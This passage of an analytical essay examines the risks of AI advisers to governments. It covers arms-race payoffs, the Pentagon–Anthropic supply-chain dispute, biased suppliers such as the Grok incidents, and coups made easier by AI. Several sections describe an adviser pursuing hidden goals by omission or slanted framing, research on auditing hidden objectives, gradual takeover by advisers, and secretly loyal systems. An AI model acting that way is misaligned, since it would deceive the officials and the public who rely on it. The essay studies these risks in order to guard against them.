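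| Payoff for racing alone | When holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 2, because the race is dangerous even for the winner | When the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back |
| 4, because the winner can control the result | Never |

In the upper row, trusted advisers could prevent the race. If each government thought the other was 40 percent likely to hold back, both would race. Advisers that raised this estimate to 60 percent would lead both to hold back. In the lower row, excellent advisers would tell both governments to race, although both would do better if both held back. The governments would need inspections or penalties to change the payoffs. Goldhaber expects advisers to help design hardware and institutions for verification, but governments would still have to accept these measures.

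Goldhaber's hope conflicts in part with Yarhi-Milo's warning about agencies that share a model. Rivals may find it easier to cooperate if their advisers reason alike, but then they may also make the same mistake and take their agreement as proof that they are right. They would be safer sharing methods of checking evidence while using models from different developers.

Goldhaber lists many doubts himself. Advisers might entrench whatever their users already believe, and groups with an agenda might market their own advisers as truthful. People may also be unable to tell whether the advice is wise. He also worries that trustworthy advisers could take longer to build than merely clever ones. A government in a race would be tempted to use the clever ones rather than wait.

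### The company behind the adviser

A government that buys its AI adviser also has to trust the company that sells it. In 2026, that trust became the subject of a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was available to military staff through Maven, a targeting and intelligence system.

*Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, a Russian translation of a *New Yorker* article by Lewis-Kraus, reports that news leaked in February that the military had used Claude in some way during the operation against Maduro. Someone at Anthropic reportedly asked the contractor Palantir what Claude had done. An official told Lewis-Kraus that the administration took this to mean that Anthropic might be an unreliable partner, an account the company denied. Anthropic also would not agree to allow every lawful use of its products, because it feared mass surveillance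 and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. About twelve hours later, the United States began bombing Iran, apparently still using Claude.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

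The government has a point, since no voter chose Anthropic to decide how the United States defends itself. But the company was trying to prevent uses that could threaten voters, and a supplier that can never refuse can't check a government that abuses its power. Banning one supplier doesn't solve the problem, because every developer can influence its models.

xAI's record shows how. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Two months later users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Trump put his question about Venezuela to Grok later that year, in a meeting with Musk himself.

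Those incidents were obvious, but a small bias would be much harder to find. Suppose a leader approves an operation only if its chance of success is above 60 percent, and unbiased estimates are spread evenly between 40 and 80 percent. A supplier that added 3 percentage points to every estimate would change about one decision in thirteen. The government would need roughly 1,000 forecasts with known outcomes to detect the bias. It could also test the model on thousands of ordinary questions, but those tests would miss a bias that appeared only when the supplier's interests were at stake.

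### An adviser with aims of its own

The adviser might also have goals that neither its supplier nor its user chose. It could pursue them without lying, by leaving an option off a list or by describing one risk vividly and mentioning another only in a footnote. The takeover by AI advisers that Kokotajlo imagined could begin this way.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. A government that rents a foreign adviser over the internet has the same access as the fourth team. Marks and colleagues also knew there was a goal to find, and one that arose by accident might be less distinct.

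Leaders could lose control even if the adviser had no such goals. World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose biggest worry was that AI models might "accidentally take over the world". A president who did better every time he followed the advice would have good reason to keep following it, and might eventually stop understanding it. Officials under his successor might no longer know how to manage without it.

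### Too few fingers on the button

An adviser that serves its user faithfully could still be dangerous if that user wants to escape the law. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a model centred on the Oval Office and thinks it could reshape constitutional limits on the president's power. A president with his own model would depend less on outside suppliers, but also less on officials who might object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a leader could replace such officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, or that someone could build a secret loyalty into the systems.

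Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". One person, or a handful, might run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Advice alone doesn't create this danger, because people still have to carry it out. The danger grows when AI systems also carry out the advice, and the same model might both write the plan and run the drones.

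Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of five officials, and each would comply 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The order would be carried out only 17 percent of the time. If AI that always obeyed replaced four of the officials, the order would be carried out 70 percent of the time.

Amodei urges extreme care with both technologies, and says that more powerful AI may need more direct and immediate oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He would bar democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people, and thinks new laws or even a constitutional amendment may be necessary. He wants an international taboo against the worst abuses, and close scrutiny of AI companies, including his own. He would also deny China advanced chips, a policy that would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

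These safeguards would also make good advice harder to use. If each of the five officials independently blocked 5 percent of sound plans by mistake, about 23 percent would be blocked overall. A government might accept that for decisions about war and alliances, which usually allow some time, but not for missile defence.

A legislature or court also needs to understand what it is overseeing. A committee with no AI adviser of its own would struggle to challenge a president who had an excellent one, so it might need equal access to the model and to the record of what the president asked. China and Russia have no independent legislature that could demand this, which might let their leaders act faster. But speed didn't help Germany in January 1917, when its military leaders chose unrestricted submarine warfare and nobody else had the power to stop them.
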